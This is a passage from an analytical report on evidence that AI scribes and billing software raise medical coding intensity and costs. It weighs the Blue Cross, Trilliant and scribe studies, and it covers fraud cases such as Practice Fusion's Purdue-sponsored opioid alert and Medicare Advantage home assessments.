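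Aslim and colleagues write that the shift to higher levels reflects care that physicians actually delivered. They reason that a scribe records a visit more completely, so visits that physicians used to undercode now get the right level. They may well be right, but the study did not check any notes against recordings. The scribe also draws on the patient's earlier notes and existing diagnoses, so a condition could appear in the note without anyone having discussed it that day. Physicians left 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unchanged.

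### Why long trends say little about scribes

The larger figures mostly come from comparisons over time. The figure of an 11% rise in work units at Riverside Health comes from Abridge, and Dai and colleagues mention no comparison group for it. They also cite a report that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine billed more high-level visits with Microsoft's scribe, and a Texas Oncology study in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

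*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, from the health-data company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of scribes. It reports that all six billed a larger share of visits at levels 4 and 5 in 2024 than in 2018. For returning patients, the share rose by about 7 to 12 percentage points. For new patients, it rose by about 12 to 20 points, and at one system it reached 80%.

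Scribes can't explain most of this period, since hospitals adopted them mainly towards the end of it. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed on January 1, 2021, from depending heavily on how much history and physical examination the physician documented to depending on medical decision making or total time. A physician who renewed prescriptions for two stable chronic illnesses after a brief examination might have billed level 3 in 2020 and level 4 in 2021 for the same care, without using AI.

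In an earlier national analysis, Trilliant found that visit levels had also risen elsewhere. The share of returning patients' visits to physicians' offices billed as level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The figures for the six systems combine levels 4 and 5 and cover one more year, so the two increases can't be subtracted, but a large part of the rise was clearly not unique to those systems.

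Trilliant's figures by diagnosis start in 2021, after the rule changed, though physicians may have taken years to adjust to it. The share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose only from 33.1% to 35.0% among returning patients with ear diseases, but from 46.6% to 62.9% in a broad category that includes checkups and follow-up care. Software can add more to the record of a visit that touches on several conditions than to one like Emily's, for a single sore ear, whether it is correcting an omission or exaggerating a passing remark.

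| Evidence on visits | Comparison group | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues, UCSF | Physicians without a scribe | 1.81 more units a week |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, five systems | Clinicians without a scribe | 0.49 more visits a week, $167 more a month |
| Aslim and colleagues, one network | Physicians not yet eligible | About 35 more work units a month |
| Riverside Health, from Abridge | None mentioned | 11% more work units |
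| Trilliant Health, six systems | None | 7 to 12 points more returning visits at levels 4 and 5 |

Trilliant considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. The evidence doesn't show fraud, but billing can rise at many health systems at once without a conspiracy if they buy products tuned to the same objective. Trilliant also describes coding as largely a matter of fixed rules, which is hard to reconcile with Oracle's trained coders disagreeing on about half of their visits.

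### The Blue Cross studies of hospital stays

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed commercial insurance claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. Blue Health Intelligence published it in March as the first of two studies. The company is the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 independent insurers covering more than 100 million people.

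Wennberg and colleagues counted a stay as complex if its diagnosis-related group (DRG) included a complication or comorbidity, and left out DRGs that have only one severity level. The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. They conclude that something caused coding to change quickly at the first group of hospitals.

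Something may have raised billing at the fast-growing hospitals, but the gap between them and the rest doesn't show this by itself, because sorting hospitals by growth will always produce a fast-growing group. If hospitals' changes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the top tenth would outgrow the rest by about 9 points on average, roughly the gap in the study.

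The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. At the fast-growing hospitals, the share of complex stays had already risen by 4.6 points by spring 2023, over a third of the total rise, and Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as the period before much AI adoption. They also compare a spring quarter with a winter one, and complex stays are more common in winter. However, between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the share rose by 9.5 points at the fast-growing hospitals and 2.0 at the rest, so season does not explain the difference between the two groups.

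Billed severity was rising well before generative AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found higher payments for major complications between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in disease severity, and a federal inspector general's report of a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. AI may have continued that trend or sped it up at some hospitals. They can't tell whether it did, because their study uses national surveys and vendors' press releases rather than data on which hospitals used which tools, and when.

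Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of that, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding intensity. They describe comparing actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had not changed. In simplified form, the added spending is

N × (s₁ − s₀) × (P₁ − P₀),

where N is the number of stays, s₀ and s₁ are the shares of complex stays before and after, and P₀ and P₁ are the prices of an ordinary stay and a complex one. If 1,000 patients are admitted, the complex share rises from 50% to 54%, and a complex stay costs $6,000 more, the added spending is $240,000. The formula gives the same answer whether those 40 patients were sicker, had better notes, or had false diagnoses. Wennberg and colleagues say that care did not rise to match, but the treatment check they report covers only one diagnosis, in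 maternity stays.

### Anemia after childbirth

That diagnosis is acute posthemorrhagic anemia (code D62), which means a patient has lost enough blood to be short of red blood cells. Listing it as a secondary diagnosis can move a stay into a higher-paying DRG. Wennberg and colleagues compared how often hospitals coded it in maternity admissions with how often they gave blood transfusions.

| Maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
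|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growing hospitals, another 8.3% of admissions received the anemia code, while another 0.4% received transfusions. The study calls this discordant care, meaning that coded severity rises without the treatment that would normally go with it. The study estimates that the code added $22 million in costs over the whole study period. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same figure for a single year.

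The table is weaker evidence of overcoding than it may seem. The fast-growing group consists of hospitals whose use of the anemia code had grown by at least 30%, so its growth is no surprise. These hospitals also started at about half the rate of the others. If 8.2% were the right rate for every hospital, about half of their rise would have corrected undercoding and the other half would have been overcoding. But the other hospitals may have been overcoding all along, or the two groups may treat different kinds of patients.

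Transfusions at the fast-growing hospitals also rose, by half, from a very low base. In 2022 those hospitals recorded one transfusion for every five anemia codes, while the others recorded one for about every seven. By 2025 the fast-growing hospitals recorded one for every ten. They appear to have started with too few anemia codes for their number of transfusions and ended with too many.

A transfusion is also too strict a test of whether a woman had anemia. Physicians usually treat milder cases with iron, and hospital claims don't reliably record iron tablets. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* describes official guidelines under which a hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if it affects the patient's care, for example by requiring clinical evaluation. A physician who rechecked a woman's low hemoglobin and prescribed iron could have a good reason to record anemia.

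The strongest evidence of false codes is one Blue Cross plan's audit of patients' charts. The plan chose a hospital system that was among the country's largest outliers, where use of the anemia code in maternity admissions had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. It reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician, and fewer than 20% met established criteria for postpartum anemia.

If the reviewed cases were typical, women who met the criteria and had the anemia code made up less than 4.7% of the system's maternity admissions. Some of those codes may have corrected earlier undercoding, but nearly 19 of every 100 women admitted would have had an anemia code they should not have had, which such a correction can't explain.

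This is still one audit of one extreme case, by an insurer that stood to save money. The study doesn't report the number of charts or the hemoglobin level that the plan required, and hospitals may use a looser definition. The plan didn't audit an ordinary hospital for comparison, or check women without the code to see how many cases the hospital had missed. The study also doesn't report whether AI suggested the codes, and a reminder from a human coding consultant could have had the same effect.

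### The $942 million estimate

The association released its second study on September 24. It estimates that more complex hospital coding cost Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, according to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026). About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses.

For major bowel surgery, the study found that partial blockages of the intestine became 55% more common as a secondary diagnosis between early 2023 and late 2025, and excess acid in the body 33% more common. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's explanation that software can easily find such diagnoses because they may be based on a single laboratory value.

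A revenue objective could plausibly show up that way. The hospital software that messages physicians about low sodium works the same way. A single abnormal result may be a passing change that needs no treatment or a real problem that nobody wrote down. The software can find both, and counting diagnoses doesn't distinguish between them.

The association's own officials are more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, who runs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president for clinical affairs, concedes that some of the change may be correct coding, though she thinks upcoding with the help of technology is more likely. She asks why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge.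 That is a good question, but one of them may have been undercoding before.

The estimates also vary a lot with the method. In the spring, Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the nationwide cost of aggressive AI-enabled coding at $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. HFMA reports that these figures cover three years. The September estimate for Blue Cross insurers alone is higher than the spring estimate of inpatient costs for the whole country. The March study analyzes only inpatient claims, so it does not support the outpatient figure, which is most of the total.

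Spread over 100 million members and two years, $942 million is about $4.70 per member per year. Any one member could easily miss that amount. An insurer would understandably care about it, and a hospital might understandably not think of it as harm.

### The reply from hospitals and vendors

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the claims about AI and coding intensity unsubstantiated. It argues that hospital patients really are sicker because the population is older, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient care. It also mentions changes in coding rules and says that AI makes coding more accurate while people still check the results.

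If hospitals now treat easier surgical patients without admitting them, the patients they do admit will be sicker on average, and the share of complex stays will rise without any change in coding. That could explain part of the bowel surgery figures, but it can't easily explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

The association treats its main number, a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, as a sign of sicker patients. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the index depends on the codes. It would also rise if hospitals coded similar patients more intensively. Longer stays or more deaths than expected would be better evidence, as long as the expected figures were not calculated from the same codes.

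The hospitals also accuse insurers of inconsistency. The same companies that doubt hospitals' codes report their members as sicker when the government pays by risk score, and some use software to downcode claims without reading the record. The charge is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a particular woman had anemia.

Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Undercoding does occur, and the Florida estimate puts it at nearly 9% of primary care visits. Busy physicians leave out long-standing conditions, and Trilliant Health adds that some physicians choose a lower code because they fear breaking the False Claims Act. A scribe that writes everything down should raise billing for both groups without adding false codes.

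In Bot Mutiny's account of the CNBC interviews, Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, says that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had missed before. He says others raise the payment even though they don't matter clinically or influence care. So there are at least three possibilities for any added code: it is true and matters to the patient, it is true but affects only the bill, or it is false.

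### How to tell correction from inflation

Suppose 10% of women at a hospital really have anemia after childbirth, but the hospital at first codes only 4%, all correctly. A few years later it codes 12.3%. The table shows two ways the coded rate could have risen. The 10% is invented, and the other figures follow from it.

| Share of all maternity admissions | Mostly correction | Mostly inflation |
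|---|---|---|
| Anemia, with the code | 10% | 4% |
| No anemia, with the code | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| Total with the code | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| Anemia, without the code | 0% | 6% |
| Share of codes that are true | 81% | 33% |

An insurer that counts codes gets 12.3% in both cases. Counting transfusions may not help much, because the women physicians used to leave uncoded probably had milder anemia. When a hospital starts coding them, the average coded patient is less sick, so transfusions per code fall, just as they would if the added codes were false. An insurer that finds discordant care therefore has good reason to review the charts, but still has to review them to learn whether the codes are true.

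The audit should include women without the code. If the software is correcting records, it should find cases that people missed, and fewer anemic women should lack the code. If it only adds codes where they are easy to justify, many anemic women will still lack it. Reviewers should not know which charts come from hospitals with AI, or which codes the hospital billed. They should rely on evidence that the billing software could not have shaped. For anemia, that means hemoglobin results rather than the diagnosis in the note, since Vohra's claims allegedly matched notes that its own software had partly written.

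The recording of an office visit is the nearest equivalent to a blood test for checking whether the billing codes are true. Trilliant argues that scribes make audits easier because they create a record of every visit, and Dai and colleagues recommend random checks of signed notes against the audio. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days, and some vendors keep neither. An insurer that questions a claim after two months may therefore have no recording to check.

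Reviewers will disagree about visit levels even with a recording, so an audit should check whether the software tends to match the higher or the lower level when they do. Take 100 visits on which two trained coders chose different levels. If the software favored neither level, and neither were more often right, it should match the higher one about 50 times. It would match the higher one 70 or more times by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such audits. Running the same visits through the software with its revenue settings turned off would be a better test, if the vendor allowed it.

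Even without patient charts, claims data can give hints about whether the added codes are true. A scribe that is only more thorough should record more conditions of every kind, including those that don't raise the payment. If paid diagnoses rise by 30% and similar unpaid ones by 2%, thoroughness is a poor explanation. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found evidence of thoroughness in hospitals with electronic records, which also recorded more of the hospital-acquired conditions for which Medicare penalized them.

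Another check is to compare patients whose insurers pay hospitals by DRG with patients whose insurers pay a fixed amount per day. If a hospital's anemia codes rise only in the first group, blood loss is unlikely to be the cause. Geruso and Layton made a similar comparison of payment rules for private Medicare plans. This method would miss software that added false codes to everyone's chart.

If a hospital is only correcting missed diagnoses, its rate should also level off near the true rate, because it can add only the cases it missed. The anemia rate at the fast-growing hospitals passed the other hospitals' 8% and ended at 12.3%. This is only weak evidence of inflation, because the true rate is unknown.

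None of these comparisons shows that AI caused the change. To test this, a health system could randomly choose which clinics get a scribe first, record visits at all of them, and have outside coders grade a sample of the recordings without knowing which clinics had a scribe. The difference between the two groups would show how much the scribe changed billing, and checking the bills against the recordings would show how much of that change matched what happened in the visits. Holmgren and colleagues also call for randomized studies. The health systems in the three visit studies already had most of what they would need for such a trial.

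### Who pays when the codes are accurate?

Even if audits found that every added code was true, payers would still spend more for the same care, because the prices were set when physicians left those codes out. Medicare's weight for a complicated stay is based on what such patients used to cost on average. When hospitals add milder cases to the category, its average cost falls, but Medicare keeps paying the old price until it recalculates the weight.

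Suppose a hospital treats 100 heart failure patients. Medicare pays $3,822 for each of the 50 with no complicating diagnosis and $5,733 for each of the 50 with an ordinary complication, for a total of $477,750. If better documentation correctly moves ten patients into the higher category, the hospital receives $19,110 more, even though no patient got an extra test or an extra day in the hospital.

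If a second hospital is identical but doesn't buy the software, and Medicare cuts the price of every stay to bring total spending back to where it was, the cut is about 2%. The first hospital keeps roughly $9,400 of its gain, and the second loses the same amount although it has changed nothing. Dai and colleagues expect safety-net clinics and small practices to adopt these tools later than large systems, so they are the most likely to lose money this way.

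If nobody cuts prices, whoever funds the insurance pays for the added billing. According to Dai and colleagues, that means taxpayers in Medicare Advantage, until the government adjusts its payments, and employers and workers in commercial insurance, through higher premiums. Patients also pay directly. Someone who owes 20% of an office visit pays about $8 more at level 4 than at level 3, and someone who hasn't met the deductible pays the whole $40 difference. A patient with several conditions who sees a physician every month could pay the extra amount many times a year without noticing any difference in care.

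Insurers can also benefit from higher billing. Federal rules require them to spend a minimum share of premiums on care (85% for large employers' plans), so an insurer whose claims rise by $85 can collect up to $100 more in premiums. The insurer may lose customers if its premiums rise faster than its competitors', but if every hospital in a region codes more intensively, those competitors face the same costs.

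There is a reasonable case for paying the higher bills. A physician who managed two chronic illnesses and billed for one was underpaid under the rules as written, and it seems odd to ask her to keep writing incomplete notes to save insurers money. But if most physicians underbilled in this way, the price of a level 3 visit already reflected it. Paying the existing rate for the higher level then gives physicians a raise that nobody decided on, and the largest raises go to those with the most thorough software.

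AI's effect on health care spending so far is hard to separate from other causes of high costs. Fortune (2026) reports that PwC, the accounting firm, lists AI as one of five possible reasons why health costs could rise by up to 9% in 2027, which would match the rate for 2026. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term and save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

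Some of the money will go to the software itself. Whaley warns of an "administrative arms race" in which hospitals and insurers both buy expensive tools that have nothing to do with providing care. A hospital may need its tool just to avoid falling behind, and the insurer may need one to check the hospital's claims. Patients and employers pay for both, even if the tools' effects on payment cancel out and every code is correct.

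## Has software built to raise revenue changed what clinicians do?

Software built to raise revenue has changed care in at least one case, which its maker admitted. Physicians who saw the software's alerts in their record system prescribed more of certain opioids. A drug company paid for the alerts, so the money came from drug sales rather than billing codes. The evidence on tools closer to billing is weaker. It shows that money influenced which laboratory physicians used and which illnesses health plans looked for, but it seldom shows what happened to patients afterwards.

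### How much do physicians respond to price?

Physicians respond to payment even when no software prompts them. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014) measured this in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, using a 1997 change in Medicare. Medicare pays more for the same service in places with higher costs, and that year it merged 210 payment regions into 89. The merger raised or lowered prices in many counties, typically by one or two percent, for reasons unrelated to their patients.

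On average, a 2% increase in payment led to 3% more care. The response took several years to develop and was strongest for elective services such as cataract surgery and colonoscopy. It was small for dialysis and cancer procedures, where physicians have less discretion. Patients did not clearly benefit. Among people with heart disease, the extra care had no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

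Some of that 3% may reflect changes in coding, because Clemens and Gottlieb measured care in relative value units, which also rise when physicians bill higher visit levels. But coding is a poor explanation for the increase in cataract operations.

Dafny found little sign of a similar change in hospital care when the prices of diagnosis categories changed, possibly because a hospital can collect a higher price for a diagnosis by recording it, while a surgeon has to operate on a cataract to bill for the operation. Revenue software should therefore affect care most where payment depends on providing a service and the clinician has discretion over whether to provide it.

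### The opioid alert

Practice Fusion supplied an electronic record system to tens of thousands of healthcare providers, generally for free. Drug companies paid it to create alerts that appeared while a clinician was seeing a patient. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in exchange for deferred prosecution, describes one of these alerts. That document uses a pseudonym for the company that paid for the alert, but the department's *Information* (2020), a set of criminal charges, identifies it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

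Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013. One early idea, which they dropped, was a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that physicians were prescribing lower doses of its leading opioid, and Practice Fusion proposed an alert to "influence provider behavior".

The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids. Purdue wanted both groups to take extended-release opioids, which earned it more money but carry a greater risk of overdose and death.

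Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue, or 5.8 to 7.8 times its cost. An employee told colleagues to leave this forecast out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. Purdue's marketers estimated that 22,500 patients would switch drugs but that the return would be only 2 to 1. Forecasts that far apart can't have been very reliable, but both companies were estimating how many patients Purdue would gain and how much it would earn from them.

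In March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay Practice Fusion $959,700, split equally among the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. In the contract, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. But in its notes from the first design call, Practice Fusion defined success as "increased prescriptions" for Purdue's drugs, adding the word "appropriately" in capital letters.

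### How the alert worked

The finished product had three alerts:

- The first encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from zero to ten.
- The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
- The third told the clinician to make a follow-up plan if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

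The clinician chose the plan from a menu of nine options. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" appeared alongside physical therapy, acetaminophen, surgery and referral to a pain specialist. Purdue's marketers had asked for the mention of extended-release opioids. The Practice Fusion employee who passed on their request was not a physician, and the chief medical officer who approved it had no experience treating pain.

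The menu contained nothing false, since physicians do treat some pain with extended-release opioids. But that same month the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised physicians to reserve these drugs for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read this advice and left it out of the menu.

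The software could therefore show a clinician a menu that included extended-release opioids for a patient who had come in with a sprained wrist in May and a bad back in July, even if she had never taken an opioid. Purdue influenced clinicians by adding an option to their software, unlike Vohra, which allegedly influenced its physicians by removing one.

A Purdue physician wrote in April 2016 that the alert could increase the use of extended-release opioids. When the physician raised concerns again in June, Purdue kept the alert as it was and changed its analysis plan so that the company would no longer measure whether prescriptions had risen.

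### Did physicians prescribe more opioids?

The alerts ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. By the end of November 2016, they had appeared in 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians.

That December, Practice Fusion told Purdue that it saw a "general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Its data also showed that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. This may be partly because those patients had the worst pain to begin with. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, but the program continued for more than two years.

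Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors concluded from that difference that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

The admitted facts do not include the two rates. The comparison is also weakened because the alerts responded to pain, so the clinicians who received them may have treated more people in pain. An internal Purdue document mentions a test group and a control group. The comparison would be much stronger if the companies had assigned clinicians to those groups at random.

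In the companies' own public presentation, the share of care plans that included opioids fell from 33.1% at the start of the program to 20.2% at the end. The number of such plans may still have risen, because clinicians with the alerts also completed 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than those without them. If the total number of plans grew by more than 64%, the number that included opioids rose. The companies also left actual prescriptions out of the analysis.

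If "tens of thousands" means 50,000, the alerts produced one additional prescription for every 4,600 shown. At that rate, most physicians could have truthfully reported that the alerts made no difference to them, even though the alerts increased Purdue's opioid sales.

The admitted facts do not include how many patients became addicted or overdosed. The harm is inferred from the known risks of the drugs, but this is a fairly safe inference if patients received the drugs against the CDC's advice.

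Practice Fusion paid $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. About $118.6 million of that settled civil claims, including allegations about thirteen other alerts that drug companies had sponsored. Practice Fusion did not admit those claims. In its settlement with the Department of Justice, Purdue agreed to plead guilty to a conspiracy over its payments to Practice Fusion.

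Practice Fusion also had to hire an outside organization to approve any sponsored alert before clinicians saw it. That organization resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it enough access to information and witnesses and had not replaced it. Practice Fusion denied this but paid a $200,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

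### Which laboratory gets the sample?

Modernizing Medicine sells medical records software to dermatologists and other specialists, who often send tissue samples to outside laboratories. In a 2022 complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Miraca, a laboratory company, had paid Modernizing Medicine to steer those samples to Miraca.

Under a 2013 contract, Miraca paid $250,000 for improved ordering and results features that no other laboratory could use. A physician who chose Miraca could attach photographs and a patient's history of melanoma to the order, and the results would return directly to the patient's record.

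Miraca also paid Modernizing Medicine for each sample, at a rate that rose with Miraca's share of a practice's orders. When a practice sent out 100 samples, Modernizing Medicine earned $30 if Miraca got 20 of them ($1.50 each) and $294.50 if it got 95 ($3.10 each).

Medicare claims for Miraca's services from users of Modernizing Medicine's record software rose from 5,315 in September 2013 to 17,705 in September 2016. Medicare paid about $68 per claim in both months, so spending rose because of volume rather than more expensive tests. Some of the added claims probably came from new customers for the software. The figures don't show that any physician took an extra biopsy, and the government's case was mainly about where physicians sent samples.

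The exclusive features may still have affected patients. The government acknowledged that the features improved care and safety, but patients whose physicians used another laboratory went without them. Modernizing Medicine could have offered the same features for every laboratory, but the contract gave it a financial reason not to.

Modernizing Medicine paid $45 million, with no determination of liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Modernizing Medicine Agrees to Pay $45 Million to Resolve Allegations*. Miraca had settled related allegations for $63.5 million in 2019.

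The government's complaint against Vohra alleged that the company's software and revenue targets led physicians to perform procedures that patients did not need. If this is true, patients had tissue removed for money, but the software's effect would be hard to separate from that of the targets.

### Diagnoses without follow-up care

The objective led to more treatment in the opioid case, but a revenue objective can have the opposite result in Medicare Advantage, because the government pays a plan for recording a diagnosis whether or not anyone treats it.

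Many plans send a nurse or another clinician to members' homes for a health risk assessment, which covers their health, risks and daily activities. The plan may then order a chart review of the visit. The contractors that do these reviews may use human coders or AI, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage* (2024).

The Inspector General found 1.7 million people with diagnoses that appeared in 2022 only in an assessment or a linked chart review, and in no record of any other visit, test, procedure or supply. These diagnoses brought plans an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023, or about $4,400 per person. Home assessments made up 13% of the records but 46% of the money, at an average of $1,869 each, compared with $365 for an assessment in a clinic.

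Plans relied on home visits much more for some illnesses than others. Among the roughly 80,000 people whose plans received payment this way for secondary hyperaldosteronism, a hormone disorder, 74% got the diagnosis at home and 3% in a clinic. UnitedHealth, the largest recipient, received $3.7 billion of the total, according to Healthcare Dive.

The Inspector General concluded that either the diagnoses were false or people with serious illnesses had gone without needed care. False diagnoses would waste public money and leave errors in patients' records. Missed care would harm patients more directly, but the home visit would not necessarily be to blame, since a person with undiagnosed heart failure would also have gone untreated.

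Another possible explanation is that plans did not submit all their service records, a concern the Inspector General raised in an earlier report on 2016 data. That report found that twenty plan companies had received millions of dollars for people with no record of any other service that year, according to *OIG* in Becker's Hospital Review.

UnitedHealth commissioned an audit of its home visits, which FTI Consulting completed in 2026. FTI checked 494 diagnoses from 200 randomly chosen visits and found that medical records supported 96.6% of them. This is good evidence that few of the diagnoses lacked documentation.

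The audit is much weaker evidence about care. Payer Perspectives' *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* points out that the audit did not examine whether anyone treated the conditions. A random sample of visits would also include illnesses that the patient's own physician already knew about, while the Inspector General counted only diagnoses with no other service record.

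It's uncertain how much of this involved software. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth*, a January 2026 Senate report based on 50,000 pages of UnitedHealth documents listed home visits, bonuses for physicians and AI-assisted chart reviews among the company's "aggressive strategies". A plan could do all of this with nurses and paper forms, though AI would let it search many more charts.

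### Testing for artery disease

Vascular disease accounted for almost $1 billion of the $7.5 billion, more than any other condition, according to CBS News. Plans can look for peripheral artery disease, a vascular condition in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow, usually to the legs.

Semler Scientific made two devices, FloChec and QuantaFlo, that test for peripheral artery disease by using light to detect changes in blood volume. In September 2025, Semler agreed to pay $29.75 million and its former distributor, Bard, $7.2 million to settle allegations that they had knowingly caused false Medicare claims for these tests, according to the Department of Justice's *Semler Scientific Inc. and Bard Peripheral Vascular Inc. to Pay Nearly $37M*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *$37 Million FCA Settlement* explains that the devices do not meet Medicare's coverage requirements for such tests.

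The settlement concerned bills for the tests. It did not establish whether patients benefited from the tests, or whether a plan used the results to raise its risk-adjusted payments. A plan would have a reason to do so if a positive result added a diagnosis for which Medicare paid the plan more.

In an invented example, a plan tests 1,000 members, of whom 100 have the disease. The test finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. If the plan records every positive result, it collects payment for 170 people, more than half of whom do not have the disease. A second, more accurate test would spare those 90 people needless worry and treatment, and might help the 80 get the right care. But the plan would have to pay for the second test and would lose the revenue from every diagnosis that test disproved. A plan that aimed only to maximize revenue would therefore test widely and skip the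 second test.

### How direct is the evidence?

The cases differ in how well the revenue objective is documented and in whether anyone showed that care changed. The table grades only the link between the revenue objective and the change in care, so a low grade doesn't mean the conduct was minor.

| Case | Revenue objective | Change in care | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | Admitted | More extended-release opioids among clinicians who got alerts | Strong, though the size is uncertain |
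| Modernizing Medicine | Alleged, with contract terms | More samples sent to one laboratory | Moderate for choice of laboratory, none for extra tests |
| Vohra | Alleged | Unneeded procedures, also alleged | Direct if true, but unproven |
| Home assessments | Built into how Medicare pays plans | No recorded follow-up for 1.7 million people | Weak, because records may be incomplete |
| Artery disease tests | Alleged false bills for tests | More testing, with unknown results for patients | Weak |
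| Clemens and Gottlieb | Higher prices, no software | About 3% more care for 2% more pay | Strong for price, indirect for software |

Practice Fusion's alert is the strongest case, but it is also the least like an administrative tool because it openly gave clinical advice, while a billing prompt only checks whether the chart is complete. The two can still work in a similar way. Practice Fusion's first alert requested only a pain score, and recording it was the first step toward the opioid menu.

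### What AI prompts could change

AI tools can now suggest a billable diagnosis while the physician can still act on it. Some do this during care, as with the messages about low sodium. Others search the chart before a visit and list possible diagnoses for the physician to confirm. DxID's forms arrived after the visit, when the physician could no longer examine the patient as she had been that day.

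A prompt during a visit can do more good and more harm than a form sent afterward. If a prompt about kidney disease appears before the visit ends, the physician can order a blood test, change a drug dose, or only click "yes". The health plan might receive the same payment in all three cases.

The studies of AI scribes described earlier leave this question open, because their main results concern visits, time and billing. Aslim and colleagues come closest to answering it. They found a gain in work units, and extra procedures might account for part of it, which would mean care had changed. But higher codes for the same care could also explain the gain.

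A health system could test this by randomly assigning physicians to see the same prompts ranked either by payment or by danger to the patient. If the two groups ordered different tests for similar patients, the payment ranking would have affected care. Practice Fusion's results suggest the trial would need to be large, because an effect too small for any one physician to notice could still add up to thousands of prescriptions.

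### When a prompt helps the patient

A software prompt can reveal an untreated illness. Physicians miss things in long charts, and a patient with early kidney disease benefits from a correct reminder even if the vendor wrote it to raise revenue. A home visit may be the only chance of a diagnosis for a health plan member who has not seen a physician all year.

UnitedHealth makes this argument for its own program. In KFF Health News' *Watchdog Calls for Tighter Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Home Visits*, a spokesperson says the visits help "identify and drive needed follow-on care" for most of the people they reach. *Flawed OIG Report Paints Misleading Picture of HRAs in Medicare Advantage*, from the insurers' trade group AHIP, makes a similar case, citing a report that home assessments can remove barriers to care and improve access to preventive services. UnitedHealth and AHIP both have an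 interest in the payments, but the claim is plausible. A plan also has some financial reason to treat the illnesses it finds, because it pays for the hospital stay if they get worse.

That reason is weaker when the hospital stay is years away and the member may have changed plans by then. It also doesn't apply to a contractor that earns a fee for each visit or diagnosis.

The agency that runs Medicare partly accepts the plans' argument. It rejected the HHS Office of Inspector General's recommendations to restrict payment for diagnoses found only through home assessments and to audit those diagnoses. It agreed only to study which conditions are most open to misuse. The Inspector General's page for the report, *Medicare Advantage*, still lists all three recommendations as unimplemented, with updates due in 2027.

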